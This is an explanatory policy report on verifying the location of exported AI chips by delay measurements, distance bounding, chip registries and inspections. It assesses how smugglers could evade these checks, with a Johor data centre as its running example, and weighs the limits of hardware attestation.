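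Alpay and Alpay did much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, 169 of these probes got a reply. The nearest probe's reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of it, and the combined readings placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The same method placed a machine with an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. That test used almost as many probes (167), but the nearest one was farther away. In both cases the readings ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

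One of the 169 probes was registered at the wrong location, and it reported a reply in under a millisecond, which would have been physically impossible from there. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with all the others, but a false reading is harder to spot with only two or three landmarks. Someone who took control of a landmark could also make it report false times. The *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) protocol combines measurements in a way that tolerates some dishonest participants. A landmark network for export control would need a similar protocol and well-secured servers.

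Landmarks can also narrow the region by calibration. Internet connections are slower than a straight fibre, so landmarks can ping one another over known distances to learn how far apart two machines with a given delay usually are. The technical plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* would convert each delay into a maximum distance using a curve that holds for about 95 percent of the measured pairs. It cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States with 450. But these maximum distances are statistical estimates, not physical limits. About one pair in 20 is farther apart than the curve predicts, and a data centre with an unusually direct connection could also be farther away than predicted.

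The machines in a data centre could also ping one another. Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of the chip-security company Caspia Technologies, described such a system to Semiconductor Engineering. It could show that one of the 125 Johor servers had left the group, but not where the group was, so a smuggler who moved all the servers together would pass the check.

### What a slow reply means

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. In its data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as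 far. That delay shows only that the other machine is within 35,600 km of Seoul, which is true of everywhere on Earth.

Routing the Johor data centre's traffic to Singapore through Kuala Lumpur would raise the minimum round trip from a fraction of a millisecond to about 6 milliseconds, which is still short enough to rule out China. A detour through Tokyo would make the round trip too long to rule out China, so the delay could not distinguish chips still in Johor from chips in Shenzhen.

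The operator can also deliberately slow the replies. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that an attacker can do only a limited amount this way, because extra delay only enlarges the region where the chip could be, and a very large region looks suspicious. This holds if the landmark uses the speed of light to convert delay to distance. If it uses the speed of signals in fibre or a calibration curve, an operator with a faster link than the landmark assumes can make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS warns of this risk, which is another reason to place landmarks close enough to the licensed site to leave a large margin.

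Because slow replies are ambiguous, IAPS proposes a fixed time limit. If a chip takes longer than the limit, the regulator cannot rule out that it is in a restricted country and treats its location as unverified. This puts the burden on the operator to produce a fast reply. An honest operator in Johor would normally have no trouble doing so, though it might have to open its firewall to the landmarks. The technical plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip, so that temporary congestion is not mistaken for a move to another country.

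A chip that is switched off cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it gives little information during shipping and storage. If the 1,000 H100s left the port of Singapore for Shenzhen instead of Johor, the landmarks would detect nothing that day. BIS could only notice later that chips due to start up in Johor had never replied.

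### Separating timing from signing

The calculations so far have assumed that the chip replies at once. In reality it has to produce a signature first, and the landmark's clock keeps running while it does so. If *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly prepare its reply, the bound becomes

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Suppose signing always takes 40 milliseconds and the reply from a Johor chip arrives after 42. Without a correction, the chip could be up to 4,200 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. Subtracting the 40 milliseconds reduces the limit to 200 km. But if signing sometimes takes only 10 milliseconds, the landmark can safely subtract only 10, and the limit is 3,200 km. A chip in Shenzhen that signed quickly would then look the same as a chip in Johor that signed slowly. The operator might also be able to speed up signing, for instance by running the chip above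 its normal speed.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way around this in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). They were concerned about fraudsters who relay messages between a genuine device and a distant verifier, which is also the worry in Johor. Their idea was to time only a very simple operation and to leave the signature until afterwards. Applied to a chip and a landmark, the protocol has three stages:

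1. Before the timing starts, the chip picks a string of random bits and keeps them secret. It sends the landmark a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them, much like a sealed envelope.
2. The landmark sends random bits of its own, one at a time, and times each reply. The chip compares each bit with the next one in its secret string and answers 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. If the landmark sends 1011 and the secret string is 0110, the replies are 1101.
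3. After the timing ends, the chip opens the commitment and signs a record of the whole exchange. The landmark checks the signature and the bits, and uses the slowest reply to calculate the distance.

Comparing two bits takes almost no time, so the slow signature no longer affects the bound. A machine in Johor relaying for a chip in Shenzhen would have to answer before the chip could help. Without the secret bits, it would have an even chance of getting each answer right, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all the answers right over 20 rounds. It could also try to get the answers early by guessing the landmark's bits and sending the guesses to the chip. But the chip would then sign a record of those guesses, and the landmark would detect that the record did not match the bits it had sent.

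Brands and Chaum had short distances in mind, where nanoseconds matter. On the internet, where milliseconds matter, a landmark could send 128 bits in one packet and get 128 back. No relay could guess that many, so the landmark could repeat the exchange with fresh bits each time and safely use the fastest reply.

The H100's ordinary attestation does not work this way, because the GPU signs the challenge together with its measurements before it sends anything. Distance bounding would need at least new firmware, and that firmware would have to keep the secret bits inside the chip until the timed exchange ended. If a chip in Shenzhen ran altered firmware that passed the bits to a computer in Johor beforehand, the computer could give the right answers on time and the chip could sign the record afterwards.

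### If the key has left the chip

Like attestation, every version of the method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone has copied the key to an ordinary computer, that computer can stay in Johor and reply to the landmark in a millisecond or two while the chip works in Shenzhen. The timing and signature will both be correct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100's key is secured.

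Better timing cannot make up for a copied key. Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal and colleagues showed in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that when only a device's position sets it apart from attackers, as when its key has been copied, it cannot prove that position to a group of verifiers if several attackers work together. The attackers can always imitate a device at the claimed position without any of them being there.

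In the simplest example, the claimed position lies on a straight line between two landmarks, one in Kuala Lumpur and one in Singapore. Each landmark sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach the claimed position together. A device that is actually there would combine the halves and send its answer to both landmarks.

Now suppose there is no device at the claimed position, but one attacker is north of it and another is south. The northern attacker copies the half from Kuala Lumpur and lets it continue south, and the southern attacker copies the half from Singapore and lets it continue north. The Singapore half reaches the northern attacker exactly when an honest device's answer from the claimed position would have, so the northern attacker has both halves and can send the answer to Kuala Lumpur on time. The southern attacker can do the same for Singapore.

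Neither more landmarks nor stronger encryption helps if there are enough attackers. Chandran and colleagues found that a device can still prove its position if the landmarks broadcast data too quickly for the attackers to store it all or pass it on. Such fast broadcasts would be hard to arrange over the internet.

The proof does not apply to an H100 whose key is still secret, because the attackers could not produce the chip's signature. The key distinguishes the chip from everybody else, so if the attackers have a copy, they can do everything the chip can, and the proof applies in full.

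Tee and Happel therefore propose to identify each chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Before the sale, someone runs a test program on each GPU with many different random seeds and records the results as its fingerprint. Later, a landmark sends the GPU one of the seeds and checks the result and the time it took. In a trial with 24 rented H200s, a single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. That is promising, but 24 GPUs are far fewer than the 1,000 in Johor. Tee and Happel have also yet to show that the fingerprints stay the same when a chip ages or gets hotter.

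Timing is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 290,000 km through fibre and back. The landmark has to subtract the running time, and a 1 percent error in that time is 29 milliseconds, which changes the distance estimate by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator could use an inconsistent running time to conceal a move, or make the program run faster to offset the extra signal delay. To show where a chip is, the program would need a much shorter or extremely consistent running time.

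Alpay and Alpay also use a fingerprint based on how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. They argue that this defeats relays because a stand-in machine would have the wrong fingerprint. But in their B200 test, the timed replies came from the host machine's network port, not the GPU, and they measured the fingerprint separately. Hashing the two results into one certificate shows that nobody changed them later, but not that the machine that answered the pings contained the GPU.

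### The H100 prototype and the cost of landmarks

A prototype has used the delay method on H100s, but few details are public. Avellar and Grunewald say the system was rudimentary but worked. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Neither account gives an error distance or the number of chips or landmarks, and neither describes any attempt to deceive the system. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed, authenticated exchange with rented servers. The measurements on the B200 and V100 are more informative about accuracy, although they timed the host machine and did not use a key on the chip.

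Under the technical plan *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's ordinary processor would handle the connection to the landmark and pass on messages that the GPU has signed. The processor must not be able to make these signatures itself, or it could respond in place of a GPU that was no longer there.

Cost estimates vary widely, mostly because they assume different networks. In a 2024 report, IAPS estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected that a few dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips are not in restricted countries. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though IAPS called these server costs extremely tentative. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That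 annual range matches the assumptions Transformer reports, which are 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips. If BIS used a single $25,000 landmark in Singapore only for the Johor order, it would cost $25 per chip per year, and the same landmark could serve every other data centre in the area. Renting existing servers would save money, as the H100 demonstration suggests, but the cheapest server is not always suitable because a cloud company's private network can add delay. The technical plan therefore recommends data centres with a direct connection to the chip owner's internet provider. None of these estimates includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

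### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has also built a delay-based system. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the company had demonstrated the system privately but not yet released it. Deccan Chronicle's version, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, added that Nvidia had confirmed the technology. The location feature is part of a program that data-centre operators can install to monitor their GPUs, apparently the service Nvidia now calls Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the program was meant to track the health, integrity and inventory of a company's GPUs.

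The software estimates a chip's location using the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the estimate would be about as good as those from other internet-based services. That may be enough to indicate which country the chip is in, but it does not prove that the chip is in a particular building.

Accounts from 2026 differ on how far along Nvidia's location feature is. In May, Dorsey wrote that Nvidia already offered customers an opt-in location monitoring service, but in September, Avellar and Grunewald described the technology as still under development. As of late 2026, Nvidia has confirmed that the technology exists and roughly how it works, but these accounts include no test of its accuracy and no evidence that it works when an operator tries to fake a chip's location.

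The service is also optional, and Nvidia designed it for chip owners. An honest operator might install it to track its equipment, but one planning to send chips to Shenzhen would have no reason to. The Johor operator may not have the choice yet, because Fleet Intelligence does not attest H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia was still examining options for offering the location feature on that generation.

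## How much smuggling would location checks catch?

A fast reply shows that one chip was near one landmark at one moment. To enforce export controls this way, BIS would have to check hundreds of thousands of chips for years and decide what to do about those that did not reply. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined how such a programme might work in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", location checks would help enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. They also warned of serious shortcomings that they thought the policy debate had neglected. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra expense could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

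### Ways to check on a chip

CSET compared five categories of method. In a physical inspection, someone visits the data centre. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends chips to the inspector, and in a video inspection, the owner shows them on camera. Inventory management tools use software to track equipment. Geolocation includes GPS, delay-based verification and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

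CSET's four criteria were that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Johor, that would roughly mean that BIS could confirm the result without relying on the operator's word, the result was accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, the operator could not easily fake it, and BIS could repeat the check a month later. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET would still let companies start with any method that meets the criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require a particular method or leave the choice open.

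Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS could introduce within about a year, and they were more generous. Apart from document checks, which they rate low, they assessed the location methods as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
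| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. A "high" rating for delay-based verification does not mean it would find most smuggled chips, and Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe several ways to evade it.

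The clearest disagreement with CSET is over random return requests, a kind of mail-in inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A small sample is enough to detect a large diversion. If smugglers had taken 400 of the 1,000 Johor chips and BIS asked for 10, the chance that all 10 would be among the 600 still there is about 0.6 percent. If the smugglers had taken only 20 chips, BIS would have about an 82 percent chance of missing the diversion with a request for 10. It would have to ask for 50 to have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it.

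The main weakness is that an owner could send the embassy a substitute chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the owner could put a missing chip's identifier on a different chip, or send a replica, and they want trained staff to look for both. A smuggler might also manage to bring back a few chips before the deadline, though probably not 50, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours.

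Video costs less than a visit, but the operator controls what the auditor sees. Avellar and Grunewald are particularly concerned that AI could replace a live feed with a synthetic one. They suggest that the auditor control an encrypted stream and make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a certain rack. They also suggest that fixed cameras carry a cryptographic certificate in their hardware and that each camera be in view of another. These measures make the video harder to fake, but the operator could still show the auditor a fake server.

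### The replica servers

According to the March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, as summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the conspirators had already sent the servers to China, so they deceived in-person inspectors with non-working replicas, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the three defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists fake compliance audits, shell companies and South-East Asian intermediaries among the methods in that month's smuggling cases.

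An inspector who counted the servers and read the stickers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, examine the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. For stronger evidence, they propose screening by serial number first, then confirming with cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip.

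A non-working replica would have failed that test because it has no chip to sign the challenge. A working server with cheaper GPUs would also have failed, because its GPUs would not have certificates for the right model. The inspector could also have recorded each chip's identity, so that staff could not get one genuine server counted several times by moving it between rooms.

A better-prepared smuggler might put a small computer inside each replica to forward the challenges to the real servers in China. To prevent this, the inspector could disconnect the server being inspected from the data centre's network and challenge it from a laptop plugged directly into it. The smuggler would then need a hidden radio link, which the inspector could look for by opening the case. A visit that includes attestation would therefore be much harder to fake than either a visit or remote attestation alone.

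### Ten million simulated scenarios

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and modelled, for each one, what physical inspections and delay-based checks would cost and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. In a companion article on cost, CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

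Landmarks cost less per missing chip found when they cover many sites, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 100 data centres the size of the one in Johor, and each is missing 20 chips. A visit costs $10,000 and reveals all 20, or $500 per missing chip. Four landmarks, at $25,000 each per year, can cover all 100 sites for $100,000. If they lead investigators to only half of the 2,000 missing chips, they cost $100 per chip found. But if Johor were the only site, one landmark that led to 10 missing chips would cost $2,500 per chip, compared with $500 for a visit. CSET also expects the delay-based method to scale better as companies deploy more chips.

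The ranking held across the range of inputs CSET tried, but the number of scenarios doesn't measure how reliable the result is, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected or how smugglers would respond to regular checks. Chips detected per dollar measures efficiency, so the cheaper method could still miss most of the smuggling.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. CSET's findings and the modest cost of landmarks weaken the objection about infrastructure. The article's other argument is harder to answer, because a GPU in Singapore would have the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary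 with ties to China.

### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler who has taken chips to Shenzhen has little reason to let them answer a landmark. A slow reply would attract attention, whereas a chip that does not reply at all looks the same as a broken one. BIS should therefore expect a list of silent chips, with few signals that point to China. A chip can be silent for at least five reasons, and BIS would need different evidence for each:

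| Why the chip is silent | What could settle the question |
|---|---|
| Someone has diverted it | The owner cannot produce it for an inspector |
| It is broken | The owner hands over the faulty chip |
| It is in storage | An inspector sees it and powers it on |
| It is offline | It replies when the server is back on, or an inspector visits a site that keeps its machines off the internet |
| Nobody ever enrolled it | The operator installs the software and opens its firewall to the landmarks |

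Voluntary enrolment could leave a large gap in location checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia reportedly requires cloud providers in the region to join its monitoring programme to get official partner status. That gives established companies a reason to enrol, but a shell company that plans to disappear in a few months can do without the status.

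Even if every chip is enrolled, most of the silent ones may be innocent. Suppose that smugglers have diverted *d* of the 1,000 Johor chips and that none of those reply. Suppose also that a share *f* of the remaining chips is silent on any given day because of repairs, faults or network trouble. Then

false alarms = *f* × (1,000 − *d*)

share of silent chips that are diverted = *d* / (*d* + false alarms)

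The table uses an invented value of 5 percent for *f*.

| Chips diverted | Silent for innocent reasons | Silent in total | Share that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 49 | 69 | 71% |
| 100 | 45 | 145 | 31% |
| 400 | 30 | 430 | 7% |

If 20 chips are missing, the check flags all of them, but it also flags 49 others. BIS could not be sure from the total that anything was wrong. The Johor servers hold eight chips each, so three extra servers under repair would add 24 chips that don't respond, more than the smugglers took.

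Waiting before flagging a silent chip reduces false alarms, because most innocent problems are temporary. If BIS flags only chips that have been silent for a month, and 1 percent of the chips that weren't smuggled stay silent that long, false alarms fall from 49 to about 10, or a third of all flagged chips. But smugglers then have a month before anyone starts to look.

Comparing sites can help even more. Suppose there are 50 data centres with 1,000 chips each. Forty-nine are honest, and the fiftieth belongs to a shell company that has sent all its chips to China. If 5 percent of the chips at the honest sites fail to reply, there are 2,450 false alarms and 1,000 diverted chips. Again, 71 percent of the alarms are false, but sorting the list by site would reveal one data centre with no replies at all. To stay hidden, smugglers would have to take a few chips from each of many sites, which would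 require more accomplices and more shipments.

Nobody knows which pattern is more common. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but that figure does not show how the smuggled chips are spread. The schemes alleged in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases were large and concentrated, and site-level comparisons should catch smuggling of that kind. Such schemes may also be the easiest for investigators to discover by other means.

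Someone has to follow up on flagged chips, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. They do not think the Trump administration's $450 million request for the agency for 2027 would fully solve the problem. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. They propose continuous delay-based checks, periodic video checks, and visits for high-risk exports or unexplained results.

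### The need for a chip registry

BIS can notice a silent chip only if it has a registry showing that the chip should have replied. Replies are also hard to interpret without a registry. A fast reply from chip 417 to the Singapore landmark is reassuring if the chip is licensed for Johor, but concerning if it is licensed for Frankfurt.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which it could also use to choose chips for return requests. CNAS similarly recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. For attestation, the registry would also have to link the serial number on the outside of a product to the device identity that the chip proves with its key. Otherwise an inspector could not tell whether a genuine reply came from the product with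 that serial number.

CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If the duty passed from buyer to buyer, it could end up with a shell company that relabels the chips and disappears. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia policing its own customers.

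The first entries could come from the factory. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, already has a complete list. The same post warns that an employee working with smugglers could alter or erase entries. Its evidence is that in August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. The case shows that insiders can be a threat, but it involved copying information and isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with a chip list.

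Later entries would depend largely on what owners report. BIS already requires data centres with "validated end user" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the logs to others. But an owner could sell chips and report them as scrapped. Failure rates offer a partial check. Staff at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications replaced about 0.45 percent of a fleet of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year. At that rate, Johor would lose four or five chips a year, so a claim of 40 would be very suspicious. A claim of 10 would be harder to challenge, because the chips might be running in hotter conditions, and even if failures were independent, 10 or more would occur by chance in about one year in 60. BIS could require owners to hand in failed chips before removing them from the registry.

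A registry also gives no information about chips never entered in it, such as those sold before it began. Avellar and Grunewald add that covering re-exports would take cooperation from resellers and foreign governments that BIS may not get everywhere. They draw a lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. BIS would similarly have to keep using tips, trade data and intelligence to find chips missing from the registry.

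### Chips in transit and storage

Switched-off chips cannot reply to a location check, which matters because some smuggled chips may never enter the data centre named in their paperwork. C4ADS identifies transshipment through South-East Asia as one of the active routes to China.

A registry can help if it sets a deadline for the first reply. If chips have to check in within 60 days of export, BIS will at least know on day 61 which ones have not. But a buyer can say that construction is late or the power supply is not ready, and this will often be true.

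*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Their combined computing power is not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. A delay-based system could not show whether those chips were still in storage in Hong Kong or had already crossed into the mainland.

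Other methods can cover part of the gap. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they consider at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices work while the chips are switched off, but they cover only selected shipments, and a smuggler who finds one can leave it behind. Inspectors could also take a test server to a warehouse, open a random sample of boxes and have the chips inside sign a challenge. That would reveal replicas, but only on the day of the visit.

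### Detection after the fact

Detecting a smuggled chip does not recover or disable it. Suppose the Johor chips reach Shenzhen five days after export, miss their 60-day deadline, and inspectors find an empty room on day 90. By then the buyers have had the chips for 85 days, and they can keep using them for years. Nvidia could revoke the chips' certificates, but a buyer who only wants computing power does not need attestation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, stresses that delay-based verification does not create a kill switch. Disabling smuggled chips would require a different mechanism, such as a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep running.

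Detection is useful mostly for preventing the next shipment. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and that the broad aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings so that they divert fewer chips in future. After an alarm about Johor, BIS could refuse the buyer's next licence, warn other sellers and trace the people behind the company. If those people have already closed the company and set up another, BIS has to identify them again under the new name.

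Sellers could limit the damage by delivering in stages. If Nvidia's distributor sent the Johor order in four lots of 250, and released each lot only after the previous one had replied from near Singapore, a buyer who diverted the first lot would get 250 chips instead of 1,000. A patient smuggler could install all four lots, let them check in, and move them afterwards, but would have to wait months and pay for a working data centre.

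## Why can attestation not vouch for the chip beneath it?

Location checks and registries depend on a signature attributed to chip 417 actually coming from that chip. Attestation can't fully establish this. BIS trusts the firmware because the hardware measured it, the measurement because a key signed it, and the key because Nvidia certified it. But the certificate is useful only if the key is still secret, and no report from the chip can verify that.

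The verifier receives only messages. If *K* is the attestation key, *n* the verifier's nonce and *m* the measurements, then

report = *n*, *m*, and a signature on both made with *K*

Anyone with a copy of the signing key *K* could sign the same report on a laptop, since Nvidia publishes the expected measurements. A field stating that the key is still secret would not help, because a forger would fill it in too.

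Checking more often does not help either. By the usual rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the key has leaked) / P(pass if it has not)

A real chip and a laptop imitating it with a copied key would both almost always pass, so a pass hardly changes the odds that the key has been copied. If BIS thinks there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has copied chip 417's key, it should still put the chance at about 1 percent after a year of daily passes. The chance might even rise slightly, because real chips sometimes break down and miss a check, while a laptop can be replaced without interrupting the passes.

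Attestation still stops anyone who does not have the key. The gap matters if somebody can get at the key or the circuits.

### What each layer rests on

Attestation depends first on Nvidia's circuit design. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives the foundations of a root of trust as immutability and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Outsiders cannot repeat the proof without the design files, and even a correct proof applies only to the design, not to a particular chip.

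TSMC then manufactures the chip, and BIS has to assume that the circuits match the design. A changed circuit could hash Nvidia's firmware but run other code, and the attestation report would still contain the expected hash. Start-up checks might miss the change because they run on the same circuits.

Attestation also assumes that no stray copy of a chip's secret key survives after the key is installed. Nertney states that, during manufacturing, Nvidia destroys every copy of an H100's secret identity key except the one in the chip's fuses, but nobody outside the process can confirm this. A leak at this stage could be much worse than an attack on one chip, since a single theft might expose the keys of a whole batch. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for their processors,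 though it calls part of this argument speculative.

Secure boot accepts any firmware that Nvidia has signed, so BIS also relies on Nvidia not to sign anything harmful. Independent review is difficult. Nertney explains that Nvidia began encrypting GPU firmware with an earlier model, the T4, to make it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses. This also hinders honest reviewers. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, is open source in Nvidia's system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) still listed proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to checking Nvidia's security claims. Even a partner as large as Google did not have the source code for one component, MCHECK, when it reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX.

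Finally, BIS relies on Nvidia's certificate service. Someone who stole the factory authority's signing key could issue certificates for GPUs that do not exist. A chip registry would help, because an invented GPU would not be on the Johor list. But the registry would have to come from manufacturing records, since a list compiled from certificates would include the false ones.

Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to do its part properly, and nearly all computing depends on similar trust in manufacturers. These reasons for trust do not apply to the chip's owner.

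### The cloud customer and the chip owner

A bank that rents a GPU in another company's data centre worries mainly about the provider's software. Google's review describes TDX as primarily a defence against a malicious or compromised host environment.

The bank also benefits from protections outside the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric access controls and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An employee who wanted to attack a running server would have to bring equipment in and out unnoticed. The provider has a reason to prevent such an attack, because it would lose other customers if the attack became known.

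In Johor, the suspect is the company that employs the guards, so it can take a server apart and work on it for months. It could also destroy 50 of the 1,000 H100s while learning how to open the others and still have 95 percent of the computing power it bought.

The owner might also be acting for a state with its own semiconductor laboratories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mainly addresses such opponents, and warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. Most smugglers have fewer resources, but even a small company that owns its servers has more time and privacy than a dishonest technician at a cloud provider.

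### What the chip makers exclude

A threat model is a maker's statement of which attacks its product should withstand. AMD (2020) treats its own hardware and security processor as fully trusted. It assumes that the server's other software, including the hypervisor and the device drivers, may be malicious. Intel (2026) sets out in a table how well its memory protections resist software and physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the attacks that Nvidia's confidential computing mode does and does not cover. The three compare as follows:

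| Maker | Protection offered | Physical attacks excluded or only partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, SEV-SNP | Against malicious host software, and against reading memory chips after the machine is off | Tampering with memory while the machine is running |
| Intel, TDX | Against software that tries to read, change or replay protected memory | Reading memory is partly covered. Changing it is partly covered in one mode and not in the other. Replay, which means putting back old contents, is not covered |
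| Nvidia, Hopper and Blackwell | Against software, rollback and replay attacks, and "basic" physical attacks | "Sophisticated" physical attacks |

AMD excludes attacks on running memory because they are very complex and require extensive local access and resources. That is reasonable for a well-guarded cloud data centre, but the Johor operator has all the local access it wants and may have the resources.

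Nvidia's threat model depends partly on Intel's and AMD's. One of Nvidia's goals is to stop anyone from reading data by intercepting it on the connections to memory. But Intel or AMD supplies the encryption for the processor's memory, and neither promises complete protection against a physical attacker. In an Intel blog post, Kodalapura lists protection against simple physical attacks among TDX's objectives, but Intel's 2026 table rates protection against any physical attack as "partial" at best.

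Nvidia also does not claim to protect against denial of service, and AMD does not guarantee that a malicious host will run a customer's virtual machine. A bank can move to another provider if that happens, but BIS has to deal with an owner who can always keep a chip from responding by switching off the machine.

These products may still work as designed, but an export-control programme that adopted them unchanged would rely on them for protection that their makers do not offer.

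### The 2025 research and the makers' responses

Research published in 2025 obtained attestation keys from server processors through physical access.

Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption was not designed to protect against such attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advised relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. Later that October, researchers extended one of the attacks to newer processors, the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. Intel confirmed this in *TEE.fail* (2025) and did not change its position.

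AMD took the same position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), it acknowledged that a physical attack had compromised encrypted data on a running machine, and said it planned no mitigations. It had given different researchers the same answer a month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

Intel pointed out that an optional mode on some newer processors adds protection against one of the attacks. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, no update can remove the underlying weakness, which will last as long as the hardware does.

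These announcements concern Intel's and AMD's processors, not the identity key inside an H100. The processor's report would be the evidence that a server in Johor was running an approved monitoring program. If the operator had the processor's key, it could falsely claim that the program was running. It could also attach a genuine GPU report to a false description of the server. It could not use the processor's key to sign for chip 417, so a location check that relied on the GPU's own key would still work.

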